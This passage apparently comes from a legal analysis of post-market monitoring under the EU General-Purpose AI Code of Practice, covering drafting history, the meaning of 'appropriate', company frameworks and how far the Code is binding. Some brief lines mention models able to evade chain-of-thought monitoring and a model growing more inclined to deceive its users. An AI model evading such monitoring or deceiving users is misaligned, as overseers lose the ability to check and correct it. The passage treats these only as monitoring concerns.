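Under Measure 9.1, signatories "will consider" the monitoring methods listed in Measure 3.5 as ways of keeping track of serious incidents. The next sentence is firmer, because signatories "will" also review other sources of information, such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They will also make it easier for users, businesses that build on the model and other third parties to report incidents to the signatory or to the authorities, by telling them about any direct reporting channels.

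Similar activities therefore have different force depending on their purpose. Searching social media for patterns of use is an example of monitoring under Measure 3.5. Under Measure 9.1, signatories commit to reviewing outside sources for signs of serious incidents, although the particular sources are only examples. A signatory that read the news and checked incident databases, but had no access to police reports, could still comply.

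Measure 3.5 also does not require a signatory to set up a reporting channel, and Measure 9.1 only requires it to tell people about channels that are "available". If it has no channel of its own, it can point them to the AI Office's. A hospital that suspects a model contributed to a patient's injury should therefore be able to find out where to report it, but the report might not go to the model's provider first.

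A signatory that reports a serious incident must also include any patterns from its monitoring that could reasonably be connected to the incident, such as a series of near misses. This is a commitment, but it covers only what the monitoring has found. If a signatory has little to include because it did little monitoring, the AI Office could ask why.

### Whether earlier drafts made the list mandatory

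None of the three drafts that the chairs published before the final text made the list of methods mandatory. Some drafts worded individual methods more firmly, and in the second draft the chairs considered numerical targets.

| Version | Monitoring itself | Methods | Numerical targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Signatories "will conduct" it | A few illustrations | None |
| Second draft, open for comment until January 2025 | A commitment for the highest risk tier, optional below it | Signatories "are encouraged to consider" a list; licence terms that make customers share evidence are a commitment | Proposed |
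| Third draft, March 2025 | Signatories "shall conduct" it, as appropriate for the risk | Signatories "shall consider a variety of suitable methods"; two kinds of information are compulsory | None |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Signatories "will conduct" it, as appropriate | Signatories take eleven examples into account | None |

Under the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), Signatories were to establish ways of gathering information, which "may vary" with how customers used the model, but the draft had no proper list of them. For models that people can download, the chairs suggested checking whether users kept to the licence, looking for evidence of real-world use and reading scientific analyses. They also asked for help in working out how providers could monitor such models at all without major side effects for users. This difficulty is a good reason not to make any one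 technique compulsory, since logging, the most obvious one, is not available to these providers.

The list first appeared in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories could monitor in whatever way best suited their business and how they released their models. The chairs explained that they did not mean to prescribe a "fixed, inflexible and potentially inappropriate single technique".

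But the second draft was also the most demanding of the four texts in some respects. Signatories that could not get enough information by other means committed to using and enforcing licence agreements that required customers to share key evidence about systemic risks. The draft also contained "potential" performance indicators. Signatories would collect evidence through at least three forms of monitoring for 75% of the risks in the highest tiers, and through at least one form for half of the risks in lower tiers. If the chairs had kept these targets, signatories would have had to meet a numerical standard, though they could still have chosen their methods.

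The chairs dropped all the performance indicators in the third draft. LexisNexis (2025), a legal publisher, described that draft as a shift from prescriptive rules to results-focused expectations. The chairs called the monitoring targets inflexible and vulnerable to "specification gaming", which means meeting a target without achieving its purpose. For instance, a company could have opened three feedback forms that nobody used and counted them as three forms of monitoring. The commitment on licence agreements became an undertaking to use best efforts to cooperate with customers, but Measure 3.5 in the final Code does not include that undertaking either.

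In a note on the changes, the chairs wrote that there was "no general requirement to use specific techniques, such as logging or licensing", and that signatories could "pick and choose" from suitable methods according to their capabilities, their business model and the risk. The note is the most direct evidence of what the drafters intended. It is only an aid to interpretation, because the final Code does not contain it, but nothing in the final wording contradicts it.

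The third draft required Signatories to collect two kinds of information. They "shall, in particular, collect" information about breaches of a model's use restrictions and the serious incidents that result. For models that are not open, they also had to collect information about aspects outsiders cannot see, such as hidden chains of thought. In the final Code, these two requirements became the tenth and eleventh examples on the list. So a provider that sells access to a model with hidden chains of thought would have had to collect information about them under the draft, but under the final text it has to consider doing so.

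The final Code is slightly stricter than the third draft about which monitoring methods a signatory should consider. Under the third draft, a signatory could have considered "a variety" of methods and ignored the rest. The final wording refers to the listed methods as a whole, so a signatory should consider all eleven.

The Code also became firmer on serious incidents. The third draft included reviewing outside sources and helping third parties to report among its examples of methods a signatory might use. In the final text, Measure 9.1 commits signatories to doing both.

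Stakeholders' comments on the monitoring list are harder to establish. In their notes, the chairs attributed most of the second draft's changes on evidence collection to requests for clearer terms, but they did not say who objected to compulsory logging or licensing, or whether anyone asked for a compulsory list. On a different measure, about responsibilities within the company, they reported that some stakeholders had read the performance indicators as compulsory, which the chairs had not intended. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the final chapter, the chairs mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" without linking either to monitoring.

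The drafting history of evaluator access is better documented. In the second and third drafts, this access was part of a separate commitment on external assessment, not the monitoring measure, which may explain why it is so much more specific than the text around it. Few respondents had objected to the first draft's version, but the second draft's wording, "non-restrictive access to deployed models", worried some stakeholders. The chairs responded in the third draft that access through an API was enough, and that companies could set stricter criteria for more sensitive versions of a model.

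In the final Code, the drafters moved this access into Measure 3.5. They added the model's chains of thought to what evaluators can see, but also narrowed the access by extending the exemption for similarly safe models, which in the third draft had applied only to external assessments before release.

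## How much choice the word "appropriate" leaves

A signatory may choose its own monitoring methods but must be able to defend the choice, because the Code commits it to "appropriate" monitoring and the glossary defines that word fairly strictly. Companies that serve a model to millions of people through their own website or API probably have the least freedom. Other large developers already analyse that kind of traffic, so a company that didn't would need to explain why.

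### The definition of "appropriate"

Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" in the glossary as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A signatory can meet this standard through best practice, through the state of the art, or through something more innovative that goes beyond the state of the art. The glossary also defines the first two:

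- Best practice is what providers of models with systemic risk accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks.
- The state of the art is the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, and it "goes beyond best practice".

Best practice is the lowest of the three levels in the definition of "appropriate". Measure 10.1, on record-keeping, repeats the same three levels when it describes the methods a signatory might rely on, which suggests that the drafters thought of them as a complete set. If so, monitoring that falls short of best practice is not appropriate. A company could object that the three levels only illustrate what is suitable and necessary.

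The words "suitable" and "necessary" also matter. A method is suitable only if it can find what the company is looking for. A satisfaction survey might show that a model gives poor medical advice, but it would not show that someone is using the model to plan a cyberattack.

The word "necessary" can reduce what a signatory has to do or limit its choice of methods. Paired with "appropriate", it resembles the proportionality test in EU law, under which a measure may not go further than its aim requires. A signatory that already learns what it needs from its logs could therefore argue that a public leaderboard is unnecessary. But if only one method can provide information the signatory needs, that method is necessary. For example, without examining its own traffic, a signatory can hardly find out whether twenty accounts are working together on an attack.

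### Why a common method becomes hard to leave out

Suppose ten companies have models with systemic risk. Eight of them run classifiers (smaller models that flag suspicious conversations) over their API traffic and regard this as the best way to catch repeated misuse. Classifiers are then best practice, or close to it. A ninth company may still do without them, but it needs an alternative that the other providers don't consider worse, and a reason for thinking it is at least as good. An example on the Code's list can thus become nearly compulsory for some companies without any change to the Code.

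Widespread use alone would not meet the definition, which depends on what providers accept as best. If all ten companies had a "thumbs down" button because it was cheap, the button would be common practice, but a company without one could fairly reply that nobody thought it was a good way to detect systemic risk.

The Code itself probably makes some methods more common, because every signatory has to consider the same eleven examples and advisers build on them. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, offers a sample Framework based on the Code. Its section on post-market monitoring has one part on monitoring methods and another on outside assessors. CSET describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations for advanced AI worldwide. If companies adopt the methods because the Code lists them, and come to regard them as the best available, the list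 will have helped create the best practice that the glossary refers to.

This standard is somewhat circular because the companies that have to meet it also set it. If most of them stopped paying bug bounties and decided that bounties were a waste of money, bounties would no longer be best practice. Providers that never signed the Code also help set the standard.

A signatory may also find it hard to know what its competitors accept as appropriate. Signatories send their full Frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office, but the public gets summaries at most. The AI Office can compare how several companies monitor their models, so it may know more about best practice than a company that claims to follow it.

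The state of the art is less circular because it includes research that no company has yet adopted. Under recital (a), signatories recognise that appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. That exception is narrow. A company might be able to show conclusively that a weak model couldn't help anyone build a nuclear weapon, but it would struggle to rule out cyberattacks using a model that is good at finding software flaws.

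Still, "often" allows exceptions, and a recital is a weaker basis for a requirement than a Measure. The three measures just before the monitoring measure commit signatories to "at least state-of-the-art" model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimation, while Measure 3.5 commits them only to "appropriate" monitoring. The drafters could have used the same phrase there if they had wanted state-of-the-art monitoring in every case. The most natural reading is that signatories should expect to need the state of the art for serious risks and be ready to explain why something less advanced is enough for the others.

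Measures 1.1 and 1.3 provide a second route to the higher standard. They require a signatory's Framework to be and remain state of the art, and the Framework includes a high-level description of how the company assesses risk. A Framework with out-of-date monitoring might fail that test, though it is arguable how much one weak part would count against the whole document.

For some risks there may be no best practice to follow. OpenAI and Google both describe their work on harmful manipulation as exploratory, although it is one of the four risks that every signatory has to assess. A company has more choice of methods for such a risk, but it can't defend its choice by pointing to what everyone else does. In Recital (g), signatories also recognise the importance of precaution where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, which counts against doing little.

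### What the monitoring has to be able to find

Recital (i) provides for "purposive interpretation", which means reading a provision in light of its purpose. The main purposes of Measure 3.5 are to find out whether a risk may have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. Measure 7.6 gives five examples of grounds for an update, which are a useful test of a company's monitoring.

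| Ground for updating the Model Report | What the company would need to know |
|---|---|
| A condition that the company said would undermine its safety case has occurred | Whatever the condition concerns, such as how often people get around the model's refusals |
| The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially | Mostly its own records, plus what others have added to the model |
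| The model's use, or the systems that include it, have changed materially | Who uses the model and for what |
| A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one | Reports from outside, including reports about competitors' models |
| New findings cast doubt on earlier tests, or better tests have appeared | Current research |

A company can learn about some of these from its own engineers. The others require several kinds of outside information, and no single method on the Code's list would supply every kind. The Code sets no minimum number of methods, but a company that used only one would probably have gaps in its information.

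A company might try to exploit the wording of Measure 7.6 by not monitoring its models. Apart from regular updates for its most capable models, it has to update a report only if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its safety case no longer holds, and without monitoring it will seldom have such grounds. Purposive interpretation is a good answer to this, because the monitoring exists to reveal those grounds.

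Under Measure 1.2, signatories must also use what they learn from monitoring to decide whether to assess a risk more deeply and whether to change their safeguards. Even good log analysis would not satisfy this if the team doing it never spoke to the people who decide on safeguards.

Purposive interpretation can help decide whether monitoring is good enough, but it can't turn a list of "examples" into requirements. Under recital (i), signatories also read the Code together with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act, so future guidance could make "appropriate" more specific.

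### Proportionality and credit for better methods

Two other recitals protect signatories' freedom to choose. Under recital (c), scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, particularly in how much detail signatories document and report. Signatories also need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

Suppose a provider offers a flagship model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, and an older model that many free models now surpass. The provider could reasonably have specialists review suspicious traffic to the flagship every day and rely on automatic alerts and incident reports for the older model. But if the older model turned out to be unusually good at manipulating people, monitoring that had been proportionate might no longer be enough.

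The comparison in recital (c) is with risk, not with the company's budget. Allowances for smaller companies have a separate basis in the Code.

In Recital (f), signatories recognise that if a provider can demonstrate equal or superior safety through more efficient alternatives, the innovation advances the state of the art and merits consideration for wider adoption. A provider that merely asserts that its approach is better cannot rely on this recital. A successful alternative may also reduce other providers' freedom later, because they may adopt it until it becomes best practice.

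Companies that signed the Code have stressed flexibility. When Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign, it praised "flexible safety standards". OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) calls for rules that are "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based". Both companies benefit from a reading of "appropriate" that leaves them more choice, so these statements are weak evidence of what the word means.

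### Records and the company's own Framework

Under Measure 10.1, a signatory keeps track of its justification for each best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method it relies on, so that it can show it to the AI Office on request. This doesn't cover methods the signatory rejects. But the same measure also covers "key decisions", and leaving out a method that most competitors use would probably count as one.

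The records can be informal, and their detail should be in proportion to the risk. A page explaining why the company analyses logs and doesn't run a leaderboard might be enough for many models.

The Code is stricter about documenting safety mitigations. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of them up to date and retain this documentation for at least ten years after the model reaches the market. The Code gives filtering a model's inputs and outputs as an example of a mitigation. So if a company uses the same classifiers to block dangerous requests and to learn about misuse, it needs a detailed description of them for the first purpose and a justification for the second. It is unclear whether the ten-year rule also covers the justifications, because the rule appears between the two sets of requirements.

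A company can also bind itself more tightly than the Code does. At the start of Measure 1.2, signatories undertake to implement the processes and measures outlined in their Framework. The Code does not require a public bug bounty for ways around a model's refusals, but if a signatory writes in its Framework that it runs one, then closes it a month later without changing the Framework, it no longer meets that undertaking.

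Under Measure 1.3, signatories can update their Frameworks, but they must explain how and why in a changelog and give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days. A signatory must also assess its Framework at least every 12 months once its model is on the market. The assessment covers any failures to follow the Framework and the reasons for them. An updated Framework must still provide for appropriate monitoring, so a company that drops an important method may need to replace it.

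This gives companies a reason to write vaguely. A company that writes "We may use bug bounties" commits itself to almost nothing, and the Code requires only a high-level description. But a vague Framework is poor evidence that the monitoring is appropriate, so the company would have to prove that some other way. A company also cannot use its Framework to reduce what the Code requires. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) states that the company "may" obtain input from independent evaluators. As a signatory, OpenAI still has to give such evaluators access to its models after release unless an exemption applies.

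### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say they do

Best practice depends on what providers accept, so their descriptions of their own monitoring are relevant evidence. OpenAI's document is the public summary of its Framework under the Code and also serves as its framework under SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic has had a Frontier Compliance Framework since December 2025 and intends to use it for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements".

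These frameworks mostly cover thresholds and safeguards, and other documents contain more detail on monitoring. Anthropic describes its reporting channels and research programmes on its Transparency Hub (updated July 2026) and its defences against misuse in a 2025 document. Google (2026) describes how it monitors its consumer products in a report on responsible AI. The table matches these descriptions to the Code's list as closely as possible.

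| Method on the Code's list | What the companies describe |
|---|---|
| User feedback | OpenAI uses support tickets and other feedback to detect incidents; Google actively asks users for feedback |
| Reporting channels and incident forms | OpenAI has external reporting forms; Anthropic has a form for security flaws and an email address for safety problems |
| Bug bounties | Anthropic pays for flaws in its classifiers and its security; Google includes bounties among the safeguards it may use |
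| Community evaluations | Anthropic has an initiative to fund evaluations that outside organisations develop |
| Dialogue with affected groups | Anthropic works with civil society on child safety and elections; OpenAI may consult "other stakeholders" |
| Monitoring of public sources | Anthropic hires firms to watch public forums and black markets; Google follows social media; OpenAI reviews activity outside its platform |
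| Support for scientific study | Anthropic gives researchers free use of its models |
| Analysis of logs | Google evaluates log data; OpenAI uses automated detection and human review; Anthropic runs classifiers that look for attempts to get around its safeguards |
| Breaches of use restrictions | OpenAI investigates potential incidents; Google looks for signs of misuse |
| Aspects that outsiders cannot see | Google may monitor chains of thought in high-risk uses within the company |

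Some of these matches are loose. Google's example of monitoring chains of thought concerns its own internal use of a model, not use by customers. Anthropic also studies millions of anonymised conversations, but for research on the economy. Anthropic's Transparency Hub links the company's practices to international commitments, such as those from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, so the hub is evidence of what the company does, not of what it promised under the Code.

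Even so, all three companies analyse how people use their models and look for information outside their own platforms. These two methods are the strongest candidates for best practice. The evidence isn't conclusive, because three companies are not the whole industry and a company that describes a method doesn't necessarily consider it the best available. But a competitor with a similar service that did neither would have a weak case that its monitoring was appropriate.

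The companies promise less than a reader might infer from the table. Google says it conducts further analysis "as appropriate", including analysis of post-market monitoring information, and "may" update its risk assessments and safeguards as a result. OpenAI writes that it may detect incidents "through various channels" and gives examples. These sentences describe what the companies do without committing them to any particular method for long. The complete Framework that a signatory gives the AI Office may be more specific than its public summary.

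OpenAI's summary is also looser than the Code on when the Model Report must be updated. Signatories have to update the report for their most capable models at least every six months unless an exception applies. One exception covers a model whose capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. OpenAI's version requires only that the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed, and doesn't mention propensities or affordances. If monitoring showed that a model had become more inclined to deceive its users but no more capable, the Code's exception would not apply, but OpenAI's version, read literally, would. OpenAI separately undertakes to update the report if its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, which would cover the more serious cases.

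In its framework, OpenAI says that many risks of harmful manipulation, such as covert campaigns to influence elections, are easier to address through monitoring after release than through tests before it. This is reasonable, because the harm depends on how people use the model and at what scale. But it means OpenAI relies on monitoring to control one of the four risks that the Code requires companies to address, so weak monitoring of manipulation would be harder to excuse.

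The other passage concerns loss of control. One of OpenAI's risk tiers covers models that can evade monitoring of their chains of thought. If a model reached that tier, reading its chains of thought would no longer be a reliable way to monitor it. A monitoring method can therefore stop being suitable because the model has improved, even if the company applies the method as before.

Two 2025 documents from the Future of Life Institute compare company frameworks with the Code more systematically. *Indicator Risk Treatment* sets the Code's provisions on safety mitigations and cybersecurity beside the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. *Indicator Risk Governance* does the same for release decisions and internal responsibilities. The comparison uses Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies from spring 2025, before the final Code existed, and both companies have since published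 frameworks with legal requirements in mind. It is therefore better evidence of the industry's starting point than of how signatories monitor their models now.

### A signatory that uses no listed method and gives no reasons

Suppose a signatory offers its model through an API and monitors it only by rerunning its own safety tests every three months. When the AI Office asks why it uses none of the eleven methods, the signatory cannot give a reason.

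This company has broken its commitments. It can't give the justification that Measure 10.1 requires for the method it relies on, and it can't show that it took the list into account. Its monitoring is also very unlikely to be appropriate, because the quarterly tests could reveal a change in the model's capabilities but not a change in how people use the model or an incident at a customer's site.

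The company could still rely on the literal reading of "and/or" in Measure 3.5, since its tests provide information about capabilities. That argument would probably fail for any model with many users.

A breach would be less clear if the company had considered the list but written nothing down. A credible explanation afterwards might be enough to show that it took the methods into account. Measure 10.1 doesn't require the company to publish its reasons, so keeping them private would not be a breach.

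### A signatory that uses three methods and documents why

A second company collects user feedback, provides an incident reporting form and runs a bug bounty. It has a ten-page document explaining why it chose these three methods and rejected the other eight on the list. The Code does not prevent a signatory from using only three methods, and the document is good evidence that the company took the list into account.

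The document doesn't settle whether the monitoring is appropriate. All three methods depend on someone choosing to report something to the company. A customer who gets a wrong answer or a researcher who wants the reward may do so, but a criminal who has found a way to get help with malicious software will not. If the model is good at writing such software and the company serves it through its own API, the three methods leave a serious gap, which competitors close in their own monitoring by analysing their own traffic.

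Suppose the company replaced the incident form with privacy-preserving analysis of its logs. It would still have three methods, but it could find misuse that nobody reported. That set of methods would be much easier to defend, although the company would still need some way to learn about incidents at businesses that build on its model.

How much more it would need depends on the risk, and the Code doesn't provide a formula for deciding this. If the model had only just crossed the threshold for systemic risk and was well behind the most advanced models, three methods might be enough. If it was one of the most capable models, the AI Office could reasonably ask why the company did less than others with similar models.

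### A signatory with a better method that is not on the list

The third company and five competitors have agreed that whenever one of them discovers a new kind of misuse, it will send the others an anonymised description within a day. The third company then checks whether the misuse works on its own model. None of the eleven examples describes such an exchange, but it warns the company earlier than public forums do, so the company has stopped searching the forums.

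The Code supports this choice. The list contains only examples, the definition of "appropriate" expressly covers methods beyond the state of the art, and in recital (e) signatories recognise the advantages of collaboration. The company still has to consider the eleven methods, monitor the model in its own products and give evaluators access, because those undertakings don't depend on which methods it chooses.

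Proving that the new method works better is the difficult part. The company could run both methods side by side for three months before abandoning the old one. Suppose it confirmed 40 new ways around its safeguards in that time, of which the exchange revealed 34 and the forum searches 19. That would be good evidence for the exchange, but the company should also look at the six that the exchange missed. If all six involved biological weapons, the exchange would be better on average but worse for one of the risks that matter most. Under the Code, signatories analyse each risk separately, so the company should probably keep searching forums for that risk.

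Recital (f) also might not cover a method that produces better results at twice the cost, because the recital describes alternatives that are at least as safe and more efficient. The company could still rely on the glossary, which has no efficiency condition.

### A signatory that publishes its model for download

The last company lets anyone download its model's parameters, so it can't see how people use the copies they run on their own computers.

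The Code doesn't require the company to log this use. Logging is only an example, and a method that the company can't carry out isn't suitable. The drafters also had models with publicly available parameters in mind, since the example about hidden chains of thought excludes them. But if the company also runs a chatbot based on the model, it has to monitor the model there, and could do so by analysing the chatbot's logs.

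Most of the other methods are still available. The company can search public forums and software repositories, where people often post modified versions of a model. It can provide reporting forms, pay bug bounties and support outside research. A watermark might help trace some of the model's outputs, although people who control the parameters can try to remove it.

It is debatable whether the company has to do more of these things because it can't keep logs. Publishing the parameters doesn't reduce the risk, and may increase it. Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists a model's release strategy, and how easily people can remove its safeguards, as possible sources of systemic risk. On a purposive reading, the company would therefore have to make up for the missing logs where it can, for instance by asking large hosting services what misuse they see. But the final Code doesn't commit companies to obtaining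 such information by contract, and the hosting services may refuse to provide it.

The timing of the release matters more for this company than for the others. If another provider discovers that its model is dangerous, it can restrict access the same day. A company that has published its parameters can remove the download page, and monitoring may give it grounds to warn people or release a safer version, but the company can't retrieve the copies already downloaded. It therefore needs a wider margin of safety before it publishes anything.

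A company could also offer a model through an API for six months, analyse the logs, and then decide whether to publish the parameters. One of the Code's examples of a safety mitigation is to withhold the parameters at first and widen access on the basis of post-market monitoring. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model involves similar strategies, such as staged access and vetted users, although Anthropic has not released that model for download. Under Google's framework, by contrast, the company may accept a lower level of security for a model's parameters if it concludes that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks.

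The Code also leaves unclear when this company may stop monitoring. Its definition covers the period until the model is retired from being made available on the market. If the company takes down its own download page, it could argue that the period has ended, but other websites may still offer copies. The definition doesn't specify whether a model distributed only by third parties is still "available".

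## What signing the Code does in law

Signing the Code changes how a company proves that it complies with the AI Act, but not what the Act requires of it. When the Commission asks a signatory how it keeps track of a model's risks after release, the signatory can show that it carries out Measure 3.5. A company that has not signed has to show in some other way that it complies, and the Commission can reject either company's answer.

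### The rule on proof in Article 55(2)

Under Article 55(2) of the amended Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, a provider of a model with systemic risk "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate that it meets the four duties in Article 55(1) "until a harmonised standard is published". A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards organisation adopts at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with one is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. A provider that relies on neither a code nor a harmonised standard "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

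A company may therefore decline to sign the Code without giving a reason, but it must then show how it meets its duties. The article doesn't define "adequate" and sets no deadline or format for this demonstration.

The rule on alternative means almost certainly applies only to providers that neither adhere to a code nor comply with a standard, although its text joins the two conditions with "or". Read literally, a signatory that followed the Code perfectly but followed no standard would also have to show alternative means, which would make reliance on the Code worthless.

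The same rule refers to an "approved" code. Until July 2026, the Commission could formally approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that it adopts to put a law into effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) abolished that power but left the word "approved" in Article 55(2), so someone could now argue that no code qualifies. Recital 41 of the amendment is a good answer to this, because it states that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate". (The recital cites Article 54(2), which concerns the representatives that foreign companies appoint in the EU, but it evidently means Article 55(2).)

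### Reliance, presumption and conclusive evidence

Descriptions of the Code often confuse three kinds of proof.

| | Who has it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on a code | A signatory that carries out the Code | The company presents its adherence as evidence, and the Commission weighs it |
| Presumption of conformity | A provider that complies with a harmonised standard | The Commission takes the company to comply unless the contrary is shown |
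| Conclusive evidence | Nobody | It would end the inquiry |

In the Code's first objective, Samwald and colleagues make clear that a company can follow the Code without having conclusively proved that it complies with the Act.

Signing the Code doesn't give a provider a "presumption of conformity", though CSET describes one as a strong incentive to sign. The European Commission's guidelines contrast the Code with harmonised standards on this point, and recital 41 of the 2026 amendment states that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The law firm William Fry reads the Commission's questions and answers as confirming that signing will count as "strong proof of compliance". That is closer to the legal position, but the Commission's current wording is milder. It calls adherence, which means carrying out the Code as well as signing it, a "simple and transparent way to demonstrate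 compliance".

Suppose a signatory analyses its logs every day, gives outside evaluators free access and records its reasons for both. It still fails for four months to notice that people are using its model to plan attacks on water systems, because its classifiers work badly in the language those people use. The company has good evidence that it adhered to the Code, but the Commission could still ask whether it assessed the risks from use, as Article 55(1) requires. If the company had complied with a harmonised standard on monitoring, the Commission would have to presume that the company's monitoring was good enough unless it could show otherwise.

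Conversely, a signatory might monitor its model well but never give evaluators access. It would then break Measure 3.5 but not necessarily Article 55, which doesn't mention access for evaluators. It could no longer use the Code as proof on this point and, like a company that never signed, would have to show in some other way that it learns enough about its model.

### What the adequacy assessment decided

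A code is useful as proof only if the authorities accept that it covers the right duties. On 1 August 2025, the Commission published an opinion that the Code "adequately covers" the duties in Articles 53 and 55, according to *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, a summary by the civil-society project CADE. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined general purpose artificial intelligence code* notes that the AI Board was to make its own assessment, and the Commission now reports that both bodies have confirmed the Code as adequate.

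The Commission assessed the text of the Code a day before the duties took effect, so the assessment could not cover any company's performance under the Code. It doesn't establish that a particular signatory complies, or that the Code is the only way to comply. It also doesn't establish how much monitoring is enough, because the text says only "appropriate".

The Commission's acceptance of the Code as adequate still helps signatories, because the Code presents its eleven monitoring methods as examples. The Commission would struggle to argue later that Article 55 requires every provider to run a bug bounty, for instance, because the Code it endorsed allows providers to do without one. It could still argue that a particular company needed a bug bounty because its other monitoring was poor.

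The opinion also dealt with performance indicators. Article 56 calls for them "as appropriate", and the chairs had dropped them during drafting. According to CADE, the Commission noted the lack of formal indicators but considered the reporting commitments adequate for current implementation. The word "current" leaves the Commission room to ask for indicators in a later version.

The assessment of the Code's adequacy is not permanent. Article 56(6) requires regular evaluation of whether the Code is achieving its objectives. The AI Office and the Board originally assessed adequacy together. Since the 2026 amendment, the Commission makes the assessment, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board", and must publish it. For example, if most signatories were monitoring their models badly in 2027 because of the vague wording of Measure 3.5, the Commission could find the Code inadequate even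 if the Board objected.

### What the Commission promises signatories and expects of others

In paragraphs 94 and 95 of its guidelines, the European Commission says that, for providers that adhere to the Code, it "will focus its enforcement activities on monitoring their adherence". It adds that these providers will benefit from greater trust because they are open about the measures they take.

Providers outside the Code "will have to report the measures they have implemented to the AI Office". The Commission also expects them to explain how those measures ensure compliance with the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" against the Code. They may receive more requests for information and for access to their models for testing throughout a model's life. The Commission explains that the AI Office will know less about how these providers comply and will typically need more detail, including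 about changes to their models.

The main benefit of signing is predictability. Questions about monitoring are likely to follow Measure 3.5 and cover whether the company considered the listed methods, how it monitors the model in its own products, and which evaluators have access. But these questions are more specific than any Article 55 would suggest on its own. For example, although the Act doesn't mention publishing criteria for evaluators' applications, a signatory that hasn't published any should expect to be asked about it.

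The gap between signatories and non-signatories is narrower than it first appears, because the AI Office expects "proactive reporting" from every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether under the Code or as part of alternative means. The Commission may count adherence in a company's favour when it sets a fine, but the guidelines do not provide immunity.

In the first year, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith and would not accuse them of breaking the Code or the Act, according to the European Commission's questions and answers. That period ended on 2 August 2026, so a signatory that still has no post-market monitoring can no longer rely on this leniency.

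### Opting out of a chapter

A company can sign some chapters of the Code and leave out others. Bertuzzi (2025) reported the Commission's confirmation of this in *AI model providers told they can opt out*, a week after the Code came out. A company that leaves out a chapter can't use the Code to prove that it meets the duties in that chapter, as the European Commission explains in its guidance on signing.

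xAI did this in one direction, by signing only the Safety and Security chapter. A company that did the opposite could rely on the Code for transparency and copyright but would need alternative adequate means for everything in Article 55, including whatever monitoring that article requires. The rest of its signature would not help it there.

The Commission's documents describe opting out of whole chapters but not of individual measures. A company that objects only to giving evaluators free access has no obvious way to exclude that undertaking when it signs the chapter. It can sign and comply, sign and breach that undertaking, or decline to sign the chapter and justify its entire approach to systemic risk by other means. The specific undertakings in Measure 3.5 therefore matter more than they appear to.

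### Whether the Code is voluntary only in name

Some companies regard the Code as a set of obligations that the EU calls voluntary. When Meta refused to sign, it complained of "legal uncertainties" and accused the EU of overreach, according to ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*. The legal argument behind this kind of complaint runs roughly as follows:

1. A company that doesn't sign must still demonstrate to the Commission that it complies.
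2. The Commission decides whether the company's means are adequate.
3. The Commission has said that it will use the Code as a benchmark.
4. A company outside the Code must therefore either do what the Code describes or justify each departure from it, which is much the same as having to follow it.

The first two steps come directly from Article 55(2), and there is good evidence for the third. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) reports the Commission's position that the Code will provide the benchmark for demonstrating compliance, and the gap analysis in the guidelines is designed as a comparison with the Code. William Fry expects that adherence may become the default path for some providers until harmonised standards exist.

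The Commission also offers signatories a "reduced administrative burden", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, which leaves companies that don't sign with a relatively heavier one. Signatories also have a say in how the Code works in practice. They have set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help apply the Code coherently. If the taskforce agrees on what "appropriate" monitoring involves, its view could influence how the AI Office judges companies that had no part in forming it.

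The European Commission replies that the Code "does not impose obligations". The Act supports this, since Article 55(2) allows for alternative means of compliance. The word "alternative" implies that these means can differ from the Code's. The guidelines offer the gap analysis as an example, so a company may explain how it complies in another way. When the European Union amended the Act, it described codes of practice as having "limited legal effect".

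The same arrangement applies under the Act to a separate code on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Businesses that don't adhere to that code may use other measures but should be able to explain and document how these comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). This is a modest demand that regulators make in many fields.

The argument's fourth step is wrong because departing from the Code is not itself a breach of the Act. Justifying a departure can take a lot of work, and a company with a small legal team might sign just to avoid it, but that doesn't make the Code binding. The Commission would still have to judge the company's measures against Article 55. If it rejected them merely because they weren't in the Code, it would be treating the Code as law, and the company could challenge that in court.

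How much pressure the Code puts on providers will depend on how the Commission responds to the first serious alternatives. The complaint that the Code is binding in practice will be much weaker if the Commission accepts a well-argued alternative, but it will prove correct if the Commission tells every non-signatory to adopt the Code's measures, even if the Act doesn't require them.

The pressure is also uneven for monitoring. Much of Measure 3.5 lets signatories choose among listed methods, so comparing a non-signatory with it can't lead to a demand for any particular one. Access for evaluators is different because the Code is specific about it and the Act doesn't mention it.

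### What a company outside the Code would have to show about monitoring

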